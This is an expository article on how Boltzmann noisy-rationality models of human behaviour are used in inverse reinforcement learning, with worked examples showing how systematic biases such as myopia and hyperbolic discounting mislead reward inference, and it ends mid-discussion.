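# Noisy-rationality models of human behaviour and how they mislead reward learning

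## How a reward is inferred from behaviour

Reward inference, or reward learning, estimates what a person wants from what they do. The estimate is a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each state or action, and a machine can then choose actions to maximise that reward. Engineers use this approach when they cannot write the reward function themselves. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives the example of putting a peg into a hole using only camera images, which requires a complicated reward function. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and finds behaviour that earns a high reward, while inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from demonstrations. This inference needs a model of how behaviour follows from goals, usually noisy rationality, which assumes that a person is more likely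 to take actions with higher value. Researchers disagree about how much harm that assumption does.

Suppose a person is using a joystick to steer a robot arm towards one of two objects, a cup at the left end of a table or a bottle at the right end. In an arrangement called shared autonomy, a computer shares the controls and could finish the movement, but only if it can tell which object the person wants. Its only evidence is how the person pushes the stick. A push to the left is some evidence for the cup, but how much depends on how often a person who wanted the bottle would also push left. Wrong pushes are common. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) uses remote control of an arm as an example of a task that people find hard because the machine moves in unfamiliar ways.

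### States, actions and values

The standard description of such a task is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (here, where the arm and the objects are), a set of actions (the pushes), the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a), and a discount factor gamma between 0 and 1. A reward t steps from now is multiplied by gamma to the power t. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In the simplest version of reward inference, the computer has all of these except the reward function.

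A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The Q-value of an action is the total discounted reward that one can expect from taking it now and following a given policy afterwards. If the policy that follows is the best one available, the Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + gamma × the average, over next states s′, of the largest Q(s′, a′)

The equation has Q on both sides, so an algorithm solves it iteratively. It starts with any guess for Q, computes the right-hand side, replaces the guess with the result, and repeats. Each repetition is a Bellman update, and if gamma is below 1, the guesses converge to a single answer.

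Suppose that grasping the cup gives a reward of 10, nothing else gives any reward, and gamma is 0.9. When the hand is beside the cup, one push away, the correct push has a Q-value of 10. When the hand is two pushes away, the best action has a Q-value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. A wrong push from beside the cup leaves the hand two pushes away, so its Q-value is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which is 1.9 less than that of the correct push.

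### The Boltzmann model

A perfectly rational person would always take the action with the highest Q-value, but nobody steers that well. A computer that assumed perfection would also be unable to infer which object a person wants once they had pushed once towards each, because those two pushes together have probability zero whichever object it is.

The Boltzmann model is the standard formula for noisy rationality. It makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its Q-value (other increasing functions would do, but the exponential has arguments of its own in its favour):

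policy(a | s) = exp(beta × Q(s, a)) ÷ the sum of exp(beta × Q(s, a′)) over all actions a′

The number beta is the rationality coefficient. If two actions are worth 1 and 0, a person with a beta of 0 chooses the better one 50% of the time. The probability rises to 73% at a beta of 1 and 99.3% at a beta of 5, and approaches 100% as beta grows without limit. Only differences between Q-values matter, since adding a constant to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. Mistakes are therefore rarer when they lose more value. Beside the cup, where the wrong push is worth 1.9 less than the right one, a person with a beta of 1 makes it about 13% of the time, compared with 27% where the difference is 1.

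*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the formula as the "standard" account of how a demonstrator's actions depend on the reward.

### From actions back to rewards

The Boltzmann model runs from reward to behaviour, and reward inference has to turn it round. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did so with Bayes' rule. The computer starts with a prior probability for each candidate reward function, multiplies it by the probability of the observed actions under that candidate, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

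P(reward | actions) is proportional to P(actions | reward) × P(reward)

The probability of a sequence of actions is the product of the probabilities of each action. The transition probabilities are the same for every candidate reward, so they cancel when the rewards are compared.

The calculation for the arm uses a simpler reward than before. Each push towards the object the person wants earns one point, and each push away from it earns nothing. The hand stays far enough from both ends of the table that no push changes what later pushes can earn, so the two Q-values always differ by exactly 1. The person wants the cup and has a beta of 1. The computer also assumes a beta of 1, so its model is right. Before the first push, the computer gives each object a 50% probability of being the one the person wants.

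A push to the left has probability 0.73 if the person wants the cup and 0.27 if the person wants the bottle. The ratio of these probabilities is e, about 2.72, so each left push multiplies the odds on the cup by e and each right push divides them by e. Suppose the person pushes left, left, right, left, left, left, right, left. Starting from even odds, the probability that the person wants the cup rises to 88% after the first two pushes, then falls to 73% after the push to the right. By the end, there have been four more left pushes than right ones, so the odds on the cup are e to the fourth power, or about 55 to 1, which is a probability of 98.2%. Two of the eight pushes went the wrong way, close to the 27% that the model predicts, and they only delayed the computer's reaching the same answer.

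The sum is easy to compute for two candidate rewards, but a continuous range of rewards cannot be listed in full, so Ramachandran and Amir drew random samples from the posterior distribution instead. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) reports that they also showed that a machine which must act on one reward function minimises its expected loss by using the average over the posterior. The full distribution can also be used to choose the next demonstration, as in the 2026 method mentioned above, which selects whichever starting point would most reduce the remaining uncertainty or most improve the resulting policy.

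The alternative is maximum likelihood, which drops the prior and picks the single reward function under which the observed actions are most probable. Let w be the reward for a push to the left, and let the reward for a push to the right be 0. The person wants the cup if w is positive and the bottle if it is negative. For six left pushes and two right ones, the likelihood is highest at the w that gives a left push a probability of 75%. At a beta of 1, that w is the natural logarithm of 3, or 1.10, while the true value is 1. More pushes would bring the estimate closer. A computer that assumed a beta of 2 would get 0.55 from the same pushes, because they give information only about the product of beta and w. Many methods fix beta at 1 and let the size of the inferred reward account for the person's actual beta.

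Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, analyse the maximum-likelihood version because it scales better to large problems. Gleave and Toyer (2022) similarly wrote that Bayesian methods had worked only in fairly simple settings, such as grids with few states.

### The soft Bellman equation and maximum entropy

The ordinary Bellman equation fits awkwardly with a noisy person. It gives the value of an action on the supposition that every later choice will be perfect, while the Boltzmann formula makes every later choice noisy too. Ramachandran and Amir accepted the mismatch. The soft Bellman equation removes it by putting a smoothed maximum in place of the largest Q-value:

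Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + gamma × the average of V(s′) over next states s′

V(s) = (1 ÷ beta) × the logarithm of the sum of exp(beta × Q(s, a)) over all actions a

For two actions worth 1 and 0, V is 1.31 at beta 1 and 1.001 at beta 5, and it approaches the ordinary maximum of 1 as beta grows. V exceeds 1 because it includes a term for randomness as well as the person's average reward. At beta 1 the average reward is 0.73, and the remaining 0.58 is the entropy of the choice, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the actions. A person who follows the soft equation therefore behaves as if randomness were rewarded.

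The bonus changes the predicted choices when some actions leave more options open than others. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a driver with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch of road. With ordinary Q-values, the driver is equally likely to take either first road, so the separate route has a probability of 50% and the other two have 25% each. With soft values, the shared road's value rises by the logarithm of 2 because it later forks. This doubles its weight, so each route has a probability of one third.

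Ziebart and colleagues started from an ambiguity rather than a theory of human error. They described each route by its features, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, and treated its reward as a weighted sum of them. The ambiguity is that many probability distributions over routes reproduce the average features of the routes drivers took. Ziebart and colleagues followed the principle of maximum entropy and chose the most random of these distributions, because any other would express preferences that the data don't support. If the outcome of every action is certain, the probability of a route is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward, and fitting the weights by maximum likelihood gives the same distribution.

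The fitting algorithm starts with a guess at the weights, works out the noisy policy that follows from them, calculates the features that this policy would produce on average, and raises the weight of any feature that the real drivers showed more of. It repeats this with the new weights until the policy's averages match the drivers'. In the arm example, the only feature was the number of left pushes. At w = 0 the model predicts four left pushes in eight, but the person made six, so w rises until the model predicts six.

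Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On 7,403 test trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. The action-by-action model with ordinary Q-values reached 77.3%, and predicting the fastest route reached 72.4%. The two noisy models thus performed closer to each other than to the fastest-route prediction. These percentages measure only how well each approach predicted routes. Nobody knows the drivers' true reward function, so the test could not show whether the method had found it.

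The 2008 method handles chance badly. It scores whole paths, including the parts that depend on luck, so it can rate a path with a high enough reward as probable even if the person could reach it only by a fluke. This biases the model towards gambles. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) introduced a version that avoids this problem. Causal entropy measures only the randomness in the person's choices, given what the person knows at the time, and excludes the randomness of the world. Gleave and Toyer show that, among the policies that match the demonstrator's average features, the one with the greatest causal entropy is the Boltzmann policy with Q-values from the soft Bellman equation and a beta of 1. The reward weights are the multipliers that enforce the match. An engineer who uses maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning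 therefore assumes a Boltzmann person, even if unintentionally.

### Noise, bias and a wrong model

Noise is the part of behaviour that varies at random from one occasion to the next, and it need not consist of errors. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists who study sequences of choices use nearly the same mathematics, but assume that the person always chooses the best action, partly for momentary reasons that the observer cannot see. Both interpretations give the computer the same probabilities, and the random part matters less as the computer observes more actions.

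A systematic bias is an error that recurs in the same direction in similar situations and so does not average out. Reddy and colleagues cite research in which people judged the motion of projectiles as though inertia had less effect than it does. A person with that belief would misjudge a heavy arm the same way each time. In a more extreme case, the person at the joystick wants the cup but believes that the stick works in reverse. The eight pushes become six to the right and two to the left, and the calculation that succeeded before now gives the bottle a probability of 98.2%. More data would make the computer more confident in this wrong answer, since eighty pushes in the same proportion would put the odds on the bottle above 10 to the 17th power to 1.

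The inference failed there because the model did not match the person. A model is misspecified when it differs from how the person really behaves, so Hong and colleagues distinguish the policy that produced the data from the one that the learner assumes. A person can be biased without the model being misspecified. If the computer's model included the reversed stick, the computer would count right pushes as evidence for the cup and give the correct object a probability of 98.2%, though whether it could infer such a belief from behaviour alone is a much harder question. A model can also be misspecified when the person has no bias. If the computer had assumed a beta of 5 for the original, merely noisy person, it would have given the cup a probability of 99.3% after the first three pushes, when the correct figure was 73%.

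Even a correct model of the person does not guarantee a unique reward function. Rawat and Rust show that the policy does not change if one picks any function of the state, adds its discounted expected value in the next state to the reward for each action, and subtracts its value in the present state. No number of demonstrations in that environment can distinguish the original reward function from the new one, yet the two can lead to different behaviour if the transition probabilities change.

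## The case for treating human error as noise

Researchers who use the Boltzmann model know that human errors are often systematic. They defend the model because several sets of assumptions about choice lead to its formula, and because they expect it to do little harm in practice if beta suits the person.

### Luce's choice axiom

The psychologist Duncan Luce derived the formula in 1959 from a condition on how a person's choices from different sets of options fit together. Let p(a, A) be the probability that the person chooses a when the options are the set A, and let p(B, A) be the probability that the choice falls anywhere in a smaller set B. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2020), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, state Luce's choice axiom as follows:

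p(a, A) = p(a, B) × p(B, A), for every set B that contains a and lies within A

Suppose a table holds a cup, several other drinking vessels, and some unrelated objects. The probability of choosing the cup from the whole table must equal the probability of choosing one of the vessels, multiplied by the probability of choosing the cup when only the vessels are available.

Now let B contain just two options, a and b. Dividing the axiom for a by the axiom for b cancels p(B, A) and shows that the odds of a against b in the large set equal their odds when nothing else is available. In the joystick example, a person with a beta of 1 favours the left push over the right by odds of 2.72 to 1. If leaving the stick alone becomes a third action, also worth nothing, the probabilities become 58% for left and 21% for each of the others, but the odds of left against right remain 2.72 to 1.

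The ratio form follows if every option has some chance of being chosen. Take any option c as a yardstick and let v(a) be the odds of a against c. These odds are the same in every set, so in a set containing c, each option's probability is v(a) times that of c. The probabilities must add up to 1, which gives

p(a, A) = v(a) ÷ the sum of v(b) over all options b in A

The same result holds for a set without c, because adding c and then removing it does not change the odds among the other options. Every v(a) is positive, so we can write it as exp(alpha(a)), which puts the formula in Boltzmann form.

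In 1977 Luce defended his choice axiom as a "canon of probabilistic rationality". Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues support him with a proof that does not require every option to have a nonzero chance of being chosen. They show that the axiom is then equivalent to choosing in two stages. The person first narrows the set to the options that are best under some consistent preference, then breaks ties among them at random, with probabilities in Luce's ratios. In that sense, the axiom is a probabilistic version of an ordinary rule of rational choice, that adding inferior options should not change what one picks.

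However, the theorem only shows that some numbers alpha(a) exist. Reward inference adds the assumption that alpha is beta times the option's value, which the axiom does not require. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues suggest that alpha may reflect past experiences and mental associations unrelated to an option's merits. A person with a habit of pushing left could satisfy Luce's axiom, and a computer that read alpha as value would mistake the habit for a preference. Another objection to the axiom is that adding a near-copy of one option can change the odds between the original ones.

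### Random errors in judging value

Economists derive the same formula by assuming that a person always picks the option that seems best at that moment. In a random utility model, the apparent value of option a is u(a) plus an error. For the choice probabilities to follow the Boltzmann formula, the errors must be independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, which has a single peak and a longer right tail. The probability that such an error is below x is exp(−exp(−x)).

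To find the probability that the person chooses a, first fix the error on a at some value x. A rival b then loses if its own error is below u(a) − u(b) + x, which has the probability

exp(−exp(−x) × exp(u(b) − u(a)))

The errors are independent, so the probability that every rival loses is the product of these terms. The next step is to average this product over x, using the Gumbel density exp(−x) × exp(−exp(−x)). Let S be the sum of exp(u(b) − u(a)) over all the options, including a, and let t = exp(−x). The average is the integral of exp(−t × S) for t from 0 to infinity, which is 1 ÷ S. This equals exp(u(a)) divided by the sum of exp(u(b)), which is the Boltzmann formula with a beta of 1. If all the errors are lambda times as large, beta becomes 1 ÷ lambda.

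Beta then measures how precisely a person judges value. Matejka and McKay derived the formula in 2015 from the related idea that a person must give up some utility to learn about the options before choosing. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues explain that lambda is then the utility given up per unit of information, so a person with a low beta (a high lambda) is sensibly declining to think harder.

The derivation assumes that errors are independent between options. Reward inference also needs them to be independent between occasions, because it multiplies the probabilities of successive actions. Someone who underestimates the inertia of a heavy arm makes the same error on every push, so the second push provides less evidence about the reward than the multiplication implies.

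### A person who settles for good enough

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a derivation that makes no claim about the person's mental process. They start from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, or accept an option that is good enough instead of finding the best. They model this as a person whose average reward is epsilon below the best available reward.

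Many patterns of choice produce the same shortfall. Suppose three options are worth 1, 0.5 and 0, and epsilon is 0.25, so the average reward is 0.75. The person might divide their choices equally between the best two options, or choose the best one three times in four and the worst one otherwise. Jeon and colleagues use the principle of maximum entropy, as Ziebart and colleagues did for routes, to pick the most random distribution with the right average.

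The calculation maximises the entropy, which is minus the sum of p × log p over the options, under the constraints that the probabilities add up to 1 and that the average reward is 0.75. Each constraint receives a multiplier, and beta is the multiplier on the reward constraint. Setting the derivative for each option to zero gives

log p(option) = beta × reward(option) + a constant

Taking exponentials turns this into the Boltzmann formula. Beta is the number that yields the stated shortfall. In this example it is 1.67, which gives the three options probabilities of 61.6%, 26.8% and 11.6%. A smaller epsilon means a higher beta, and beta grows without limit as epsilon approaches zero. Beta is 0 if the person does only as well as random choice (an epsilon of 0.5 here) and negative if they do worse.

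The translation of Simon is loose because his satisficer rejects any option below the threshold, while this one accepts the worst option more than a tenth of the time. The derivation does justify a modelling policy for an observer who knows how well a person does on average but not which mistakes they make. The person who divides their choices between the best two options has the same epsilon, and so the same beta, as one who errs at random. An observer who knew about that pattern should add it as a constraint, and the most random distribution would then no longer be the Boltzmann distribution.

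### One formula for many kinds of evidence

The practical argument is that engineers seldom have such knowledge. The Boltzmann model has only one parameter to set, and it predicts behaviour in any environment whose transition probabilities the computer knows, including environments where nobody has recorded human behaviour. A model trained only on past behaviour would need examples from those environments or similar ones.

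Jeon and colleagues apply the formula to almost anything a person does around a robot. They treat each behaviour as a choice from a set of options, which may be implicit, and map each option to one or more of the robot's possible movements. They call this mapping the grounding. The probability that the person chooses an option is then proportional to exp(beta × reward), where the reward is that of the movement the option stands for, or the average if it stands for several.

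| What the person does | Options the person had | Movement that each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two paths | The two paths shown | The path itself |
| Demonstrates a task | Every path the person could have shown | The path itself |
| Pushes the robot off course | Every push the person could have given | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | The path so far followed by standing still, or the rest of the planned path |
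| Gives an instruction | Every instruction in the robot's repertoire | A random path among those that fit the words |

Much of what a person's choice reveals can depend on the options they had. A robot told not to go into the water could obey by never moving, but a person who wanted it to stay still would probably have said so. The formula accounts for this by comparing the instruction given with the instructions available. It likewise treats switching a robot off as evidence that whatever the robot was about to do had a low reward.

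Using one formula for every kind of feedback also lets the computer combine evidence by multiplying the probabilities of all the observations, with a separate beta for each kind if necessary. In a case study with a simulated robot arm, Jeon and colleagues started from a hand-written reward that balanced efficiency against distance from a person and from a table. That reward worked in two training environments, but many other rewards fitted the same behaviour there and produced very different paths in two new environments. Adding one improved path and one comparison left only rewards that produced the correct path in all four environments. The case study treated each piece of feedback as a strict constraint, equivalent to an infinite beta, so it shows how evidence combines but not how the method handles mistakes.

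Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the computer can be wrong about the options a person was choosing from, and that if its model of the person is misspecified, it may infer a worse reward function than a designer could write by hand.

### Fitting beta to a biased person

The model's defenders need some reason to think this second danger is manageable. The main evidence is *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), which appeared at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2023. In it, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues claim that a Boltzmann model with a fitted beta can approximate many systematic biases well enough to improve reward inference.

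Ghosal and colleagues worked mostly in simulation, on a 10 by 10 grid of tiles in four colours, with a goal in one corner. The unknown reward function assigned a number to each colour, and they compared 1,000 candidates. To fit beta, they took five pieces of feedback from the simulated person on each of four known reward functions and chose the beta that made this feedback most probable. They then took five pieces of feedback on an unknown reward function and averaged the candidates, weighted by their posterior probabilities. They measured the result by normalised regret, which is 0 if the inferred reward leads to behaviour as good as the true reward would and 1 if the behaviour is no better than random.

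The experiment compared a default computer that used a beta of 1, a fitted one that used the calibrated beta, and an "oracle" that was given the simulated person's exact choice rule. When the person was a very noisy Boltzmann chooser, the fitted computer did much better than the default and about as well as the oracle. This held for demonstrations, comparisons, and feedback in which the person chose when to stop the robot.

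Overestimating beta did much more damage than underestimating it. A computer that assumes too high a beta assigns mistakes almost no probability, so it treats a single slip at the joystick as strong evidence for the wrong object. Ghosal and colleagues prove that, after a mistaken choice, the likelihood of the true reward is at most exp(−beta × the value lost), which shrinks exponentially as the assumed beta rises. Too low a beta makes the computer cautious instead.

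They also try to prove that assuming a low beta does no harm when the person always chooses perfectly, because the true reward then remains a maximum-likelihood estimate at any beta. The proof is incomplete because it shows that the person's choice is the best option under the true reward, but not that the true reward makes this choice more probable than every rival reward does. A rival that exaggerates the advantage of the chosen option can have a higher likelihood. The advice to err on the low side therefore rests mainly on the simulations, and it applies to the resulting behaviour rather than the inferred reward values. When the default beta was too low, those values were less accurate even though regret stayed low.

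How much beta matters also depends on how the experiment scales the rewards. Ghosal and colleagues gave all candidate rewards the same overall size, so rescaling the reward could not compensate for a wrong beta as it did in the maximum-likelihood example with the arm. That kind of compensation can work as long as a method uses only one kind of feedback.

### Three simulated biases

Ghosal and colleagues then simulated people with systematic biases. Each person was a Boltzmann chooser with a beta of 1, but applied the formula to distorted values:

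- A myopic person used a discount factor that was too low.
- A person with an extremal bias gave too much weight to the most intense moment of an experience. At one end of the scale, this person cared only about the highest single reward on a path.
- An optimistic person believed that good outcomes were more likely than they were, and a pessimistic person believed the reverse.

The default beta of 1 thus matched the random part of these people's behaviour exactly and left out only the bias. For demonstrations, a fitted beta still reduced regret under the myopic and extremal biases. With both biases together, each at a setting of 0.5, regret was 0.37 (standard error 0.12) for the default computer, 0.11 (0.08) for the fitted one and 0.05 (0.10) for the oracle. The difference between the fitted computer and the oracle could therefore be due to chance. Fitting beta also helped with these two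 biases in a simulation of a car on a three-lane road.

Suppose that a myopic person uses a discount factor of 0.5 in the version of the arm example where grasping the cup earns 10 and the true factor is 0.9. Five pushes from the cup, the right push is worth 1.25 more than the wrong one, but this person feels a difference of only 0.47 and chooses correctly 62% of the time instead of 78%. An unbiased person with a beta of 0.38 would also choose correctly 62% of the time, so a lower beta can describe the bias as extra noise. Beside the cup, however, the myopic person feels a difference of 7.5 where the true one is 1.9, which matches a beta of 3.9. A single beta has to compromise between the two values. It can do so here because the person still favours the correct direction everywhere, which might not be true if a small reward lay nearby and a larger one far away.

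### A test with seven people

Ghosal and colleagues also recruited seven people, aged 21 to 58, to use the same kind of grid. The screen showed the reward for each colour, so the researchers knew what each participant was trying to maximise. Each participant gave five demonstrations and answered five comparisons for each of five reward functions. To make the demonstrations difficult, the researchers had the grid update six times a second and the marker keep sliding in its last direction unless the participant pressed a key. Comparisons had no time limit. The researchers fitted beta on four of the reward functions and tested inference on the fifth. They repeated this with each reward function as the test, giving 35 trials across the seven participants.

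A fitted beta gave significantly better results than the default for demonstrations (p = 0.02), but not for comparisons (p = 0.34), which participants answered almost perfectly. The gain was clearest when the computer could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001), because beta then affects which questions it asks as well as how it interprets the answers. The simulations had already shown that demonstrations are more informative when a person is highly rational, while comparisons are more informative when the person is very noisy, because a well-chosen pair excludes all the answers that would reveal little. A computer that uses the same beta for every kind of feedback may therefore keep requesting demonstrations from someone who is bad at giving them.

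Real human feedback makes this study more valuable than another simulation, but the test favours the noise model, because time pressure and slippery controls probably produce errors closer to noise than a false belief would. Seven people supplied all 35 trials, so the p-values overstate the evidence if the test treated the trials as independent. Nobody has an exact model of a real person to use as an oracle, so the study could show that fitting beta was better than setting it to 1, but not how much was still lost to bias.

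### Where fitting fails

Fitting beta did not improve results for optimistic people. Their best beta varied considerably from one reward function to another, so a value calibrated on known rewards did not carry over to the unknown one. At the most extreme levels of optimism and pessimism, no reward function made the Boltzmann model match the person's behaviour closely. For simulated people who were myopic about when to stop the robot, the gain was slight and not significant. The computer with the fitted beta also often did much worse than the oracle on single biases, including some on which it beat the default.

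Extreme myopia caused a different problem. With a discount factor of 0.1, the best beta was nearly constant across reward functions and the Boltzmann model reproduced the behaviour well, yet the fitted computer did worse than the oracle. Many reward functions explained the behaviour about equally well, so a good fit did not identify the true one. An engineer therefore cannot confirm that fitting has worked just by checking how well the model predicts the person's behaviour.

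Calibrating beta is hard outside the laboratory, because the engineer must give someone a known reward to pursue and hope that they make the same kinds of mistakes when pursuing their own. Ghosal and colleagues suggest fitting beta and the unknown reward together, but they did not test this.

*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) proposes replacing the single beta with a function of the state, so that a person can be reliable in familiar situations and erratic in others. Some work on language models similarly lets beta differ between responses. Lerner's model multiplies the reward in each state by the beta for that state, so an observer cannot separate the two using one person's behaviour. Lerner therefore assumes several people who share a reward function but differ in skill. The results are very preliminary. Lerner reports informally recovering the right parameters from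 simulated agents that followed the proposed model in a small grid world, but did not carry out the planned experiments with human data.

Relying on a fitted beta assumes that the right beta makes a wrong model harmless enough. This holds only if a person's biases mostly weaken the evidence about what they want rather than reverse it. A low beta can discount weak evidence, but if a person believes that the joystick works in reverse, beta can at best fall to zero, so that the model ignores their pushes altogether. Chan, Critch and Dragan, whose method of simulating biases Ghosal and colleagues adopted, had reached the opposite conclusion about treating a biased person as merely noisy. Ghosal and colleagues themselves warn against making robots interpret all human behaviour through a fitted beta, especially where safety is at stake.

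## The case for modelling errors as systematic

The main reason to model errors as systematic is that some biases mislead the computer more with every observation. The reversed joystick was an extreme case, but a short calculation shows that ordinary impatience can have the same effect.

### How a bias adds up

Each day, a person chooses between a vending machine snack worth 1, which arrives one step later, and a canteen meal worth R, which arrives four steps later. The true value of R is 3, but the computer assigns equal probability to 3 and 0.5.

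The discount factor in the person's true objective is 0.9 per step. At the moment of choice, the snack is worth 0.9 and the meal is worth 3 × 0.9⁴, or 1.97, so the meal is much better. But the person is myopic and acts as if the discount factor were 0.5, so the snack feels worth 0.5 and the meal only 0.19. With a beta of 2, they take the snack about 65% of the time.

The computer correctly assumes a beta of 2 but wrongly assumes that the person discounts at 0.9. Its model gives these probabilities:

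| Choice | If R is 3 | If R is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Snack | 10.6% | 75.8% |
| Meal | 89.4% | 24.2% |

Each snack multiplies the odds on the wrong R by about 7.2, adding 1.97 to the log-odds, and each meal divides them by about 3.7, subtracting 1.31. Since the person takes the snack 65% of the time, the log-odds on the wrong R rise by about 0.83 per choice on average. Ten choices add about 8.3, which corresponds to odds of about 4,000 to 1 that R is 0.5.

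Noise does not accumulate in this way. A person who really discounted at 0.9 would still take the snack 10.6% of the time, and each snack would shift the computer's odds in the wrong direction by the same factor of 7.2. But the evidence from the meals would outweigh the evidence from the snacks, and the log-odds would move towards the truth by an average of 0.96 per choice.

A computer that knew the myopic person's discount factor was 0.5 would also approach the truth, but only by about 0.011 per choice, so it would need around 280 choices to reach odds of 20 to 1. The person discounts the distant meal so heavily that they behave almost the same whether R is 3 or 0.5, taking the snack 65% of the time in the first case and 72% in the second. The right model prevents the false conclusion, but the person's choices still contain little information about R.

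Fitting beta does not correct the wrong model either. If an engineer calibrates it on this task, with R known to be 3 and the discount factor still set to 0.9, the model predicts for any positive beta that the person will usually take the meal, and they usually don't. The best non-negative value is 0, at which the behaviour no longer misleads the computer but gives it no information about R. A beta of about −0.59 would match the 65%, but the computer would then count every snack as evidence for a larger R, even if the person disliked the canteen. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues more generally that if the Boltzmann model cannot explain behaviour when the reward is known, it cannot recover the correct reward from behaviour alone.

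Checking the model's predictions would not reveal the problem, as with extreme myopia in the simulations by Ghosal and colleagues. If the computer could consider any value of R, it would estimate R at about 0.90, because its model then predicts snacks exactly 65% of the time. A machine acting on that estimate would fetch the snack every day.

Steinhardt and Evans worked through a similar case in a 2017 essay on misspecified models in inverse reinforcement learning. Alice, an imaginary procrastinator, has nine days to finish a tedious task such as writing a paper. Doing the work lowers her utility by 1, completing it earns her an unknown reward R, and a small penalty grows with each day of delay. A perfectly rational person would do the work on the first day or never, but Alice does it on the last possible day. After six days of waiting, a model that allows only for random noise assigns a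 very high probability to R being less than 1. Once she does the work, the estimate of R returns almost to its starting point, because under this model her whole sequence of choices is plausible only if she acts very randomly. A model that also allows for a form of impatience called hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to R being less than 1.

Steinhardt and Evans add that long plans make such errors hard to detect. If someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve something on day 100, a model in which they enjoy boring work will predict their behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A model with a more accurate account of their goals could easily predict worse if it contained a few minor errors.

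### Biases as changes to the Bellman update

To include a bias in the model, an engineer needs a formula for it. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, produced a catalogue by changing one part of the Bellman update at a time. Written for the value of a state, the ordinary update replaces V(s) with the following quantity for whichever action makes it largest:

the sum over next states s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × (r + gamma × V(s′))

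The simulated person plans with an altered update and so arrives at different values. Noisy rationality is one of the alterations, since it replaces the largest value with an average that favours the better actions. The others describe systematic biases:

| Bias | Change to the update | Everyday case |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of control | Raise each probability P to the power n, then rescale so that they add up to 1 | A commuter treats a tight connection as almost certain |
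| Optimism or pessimism | Multiply each P by exp(omega × (r + gamma × V(s′))), then rescale; omega is positive for an optimist | A gambler overrates the chance of a big win |
| Loss aversion | Replace a gain r with log(1 + r), and a loss of size r with −c × log(1 + r) | Someone refuses a coin toss that favours them |
| Extremal bias | Replace r + gamma × V(s′) with the larger of r and (1 − alpha) × r + alpha × V(s′) | A traveller judges a holiday by its best day |
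| Low discount factor | Use a smaller gamma | Someone buys the snack and misses the meal |
| Short horizon | Perform only h updates, starting with every value at 0 | A driver plans only as far as the next junction |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Replace r + gamma × V(s′) with (r + V(s′)) ÷ (1 + k × V(s′)) | An hour's delay matters a lot today but hardly at all next month |

The first two biases change what the person believes about the world. If the commuter makes the connection 80% of the time, an n of 2 raises their estimate to 94%. But the formula inflates the probability of the most likely outcome whether or not the person wants it. With the same n, a gambler with a 20% chance of winning would estimate that chance at 6%, which is a poor description of someone who thinks they can control the dice.

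The optimism formula suits the gambler better. With an omega of 1, a 20% chance of winning a prize worth 1 feels like 40%, while the same chance of a prize worth 3 feels like 83%. The size of the distortion depends on the rewards at stake, which may be why Ghosal and colleagues found that a beta calibrated on an optimist's known rewards did not carry over to an unknown reward. Neither formula covers the person who thinks the joystick works in reverse. For that, the model needs to replace the true transition probabilities with the person's internal dynamics, meaning their own beliefs about what their actions will do, as Reddy and colleagues do.

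Loss aversion distorts a person's rewards but not their beliefs. Suppose a coin toss pays 10 for heads and costs 6 for tails, an average gain of 2. With the loss weight c equal to 2, the gain feels like log 11, or 2.40, and the loss feels like 2 × log 7, or 3.89, so the person will usually decline. A computer that assumed undistorted rewards would treat the refusal as evidence that the prize mattered less to them than the stake.

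A short horizon can remove all information about R from a choice. If the person choosing lunch looked only three steps ahead, the meal would not influence their choice, so nobody could learn R from that choice, even with a perfect model of the person.

The formula for hyperbolic discounting cannot model a person who makes a plan and then abandons it. Repeating the update gives a single reward of size R, delayed by d steps, a value of R ÷ (1 + k × d × R). This value falls hyperbolically with delay, steeply at first and then more gradually. But a person comparing two such rewards prefers the one with the smaller 1 ÷ R + k × d, and adding the same delay to both never changes which one that is. Modelling procrastination and temptation requires preferences that change as a reward comes closer.

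### False beliefs and abandoned plans

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a model that allows for abandoned plans. The model divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + k × d. Suppose k is 1, a doughnut is worth 10, and a meal at a vegetarian cafe two steps beyond the doughnut shop is worth 15. Six steps before the shop, the doughnut is worth 10 ÷ 7, or 1.43, and the meal 15 ÷ 9, or 1.67, so the person heads for the cafe. At the shop door, the doughnut is worth 10 and the meal only 5, so the person goes in.

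Exponential discounting cannot produce this reversal, however low gamma is. As Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski explain in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (2022), the ratio between two exponential discounts depends only on the time between the rewards, while the ratio between two hyperbolic discounts also depends on how far away both rewards are.

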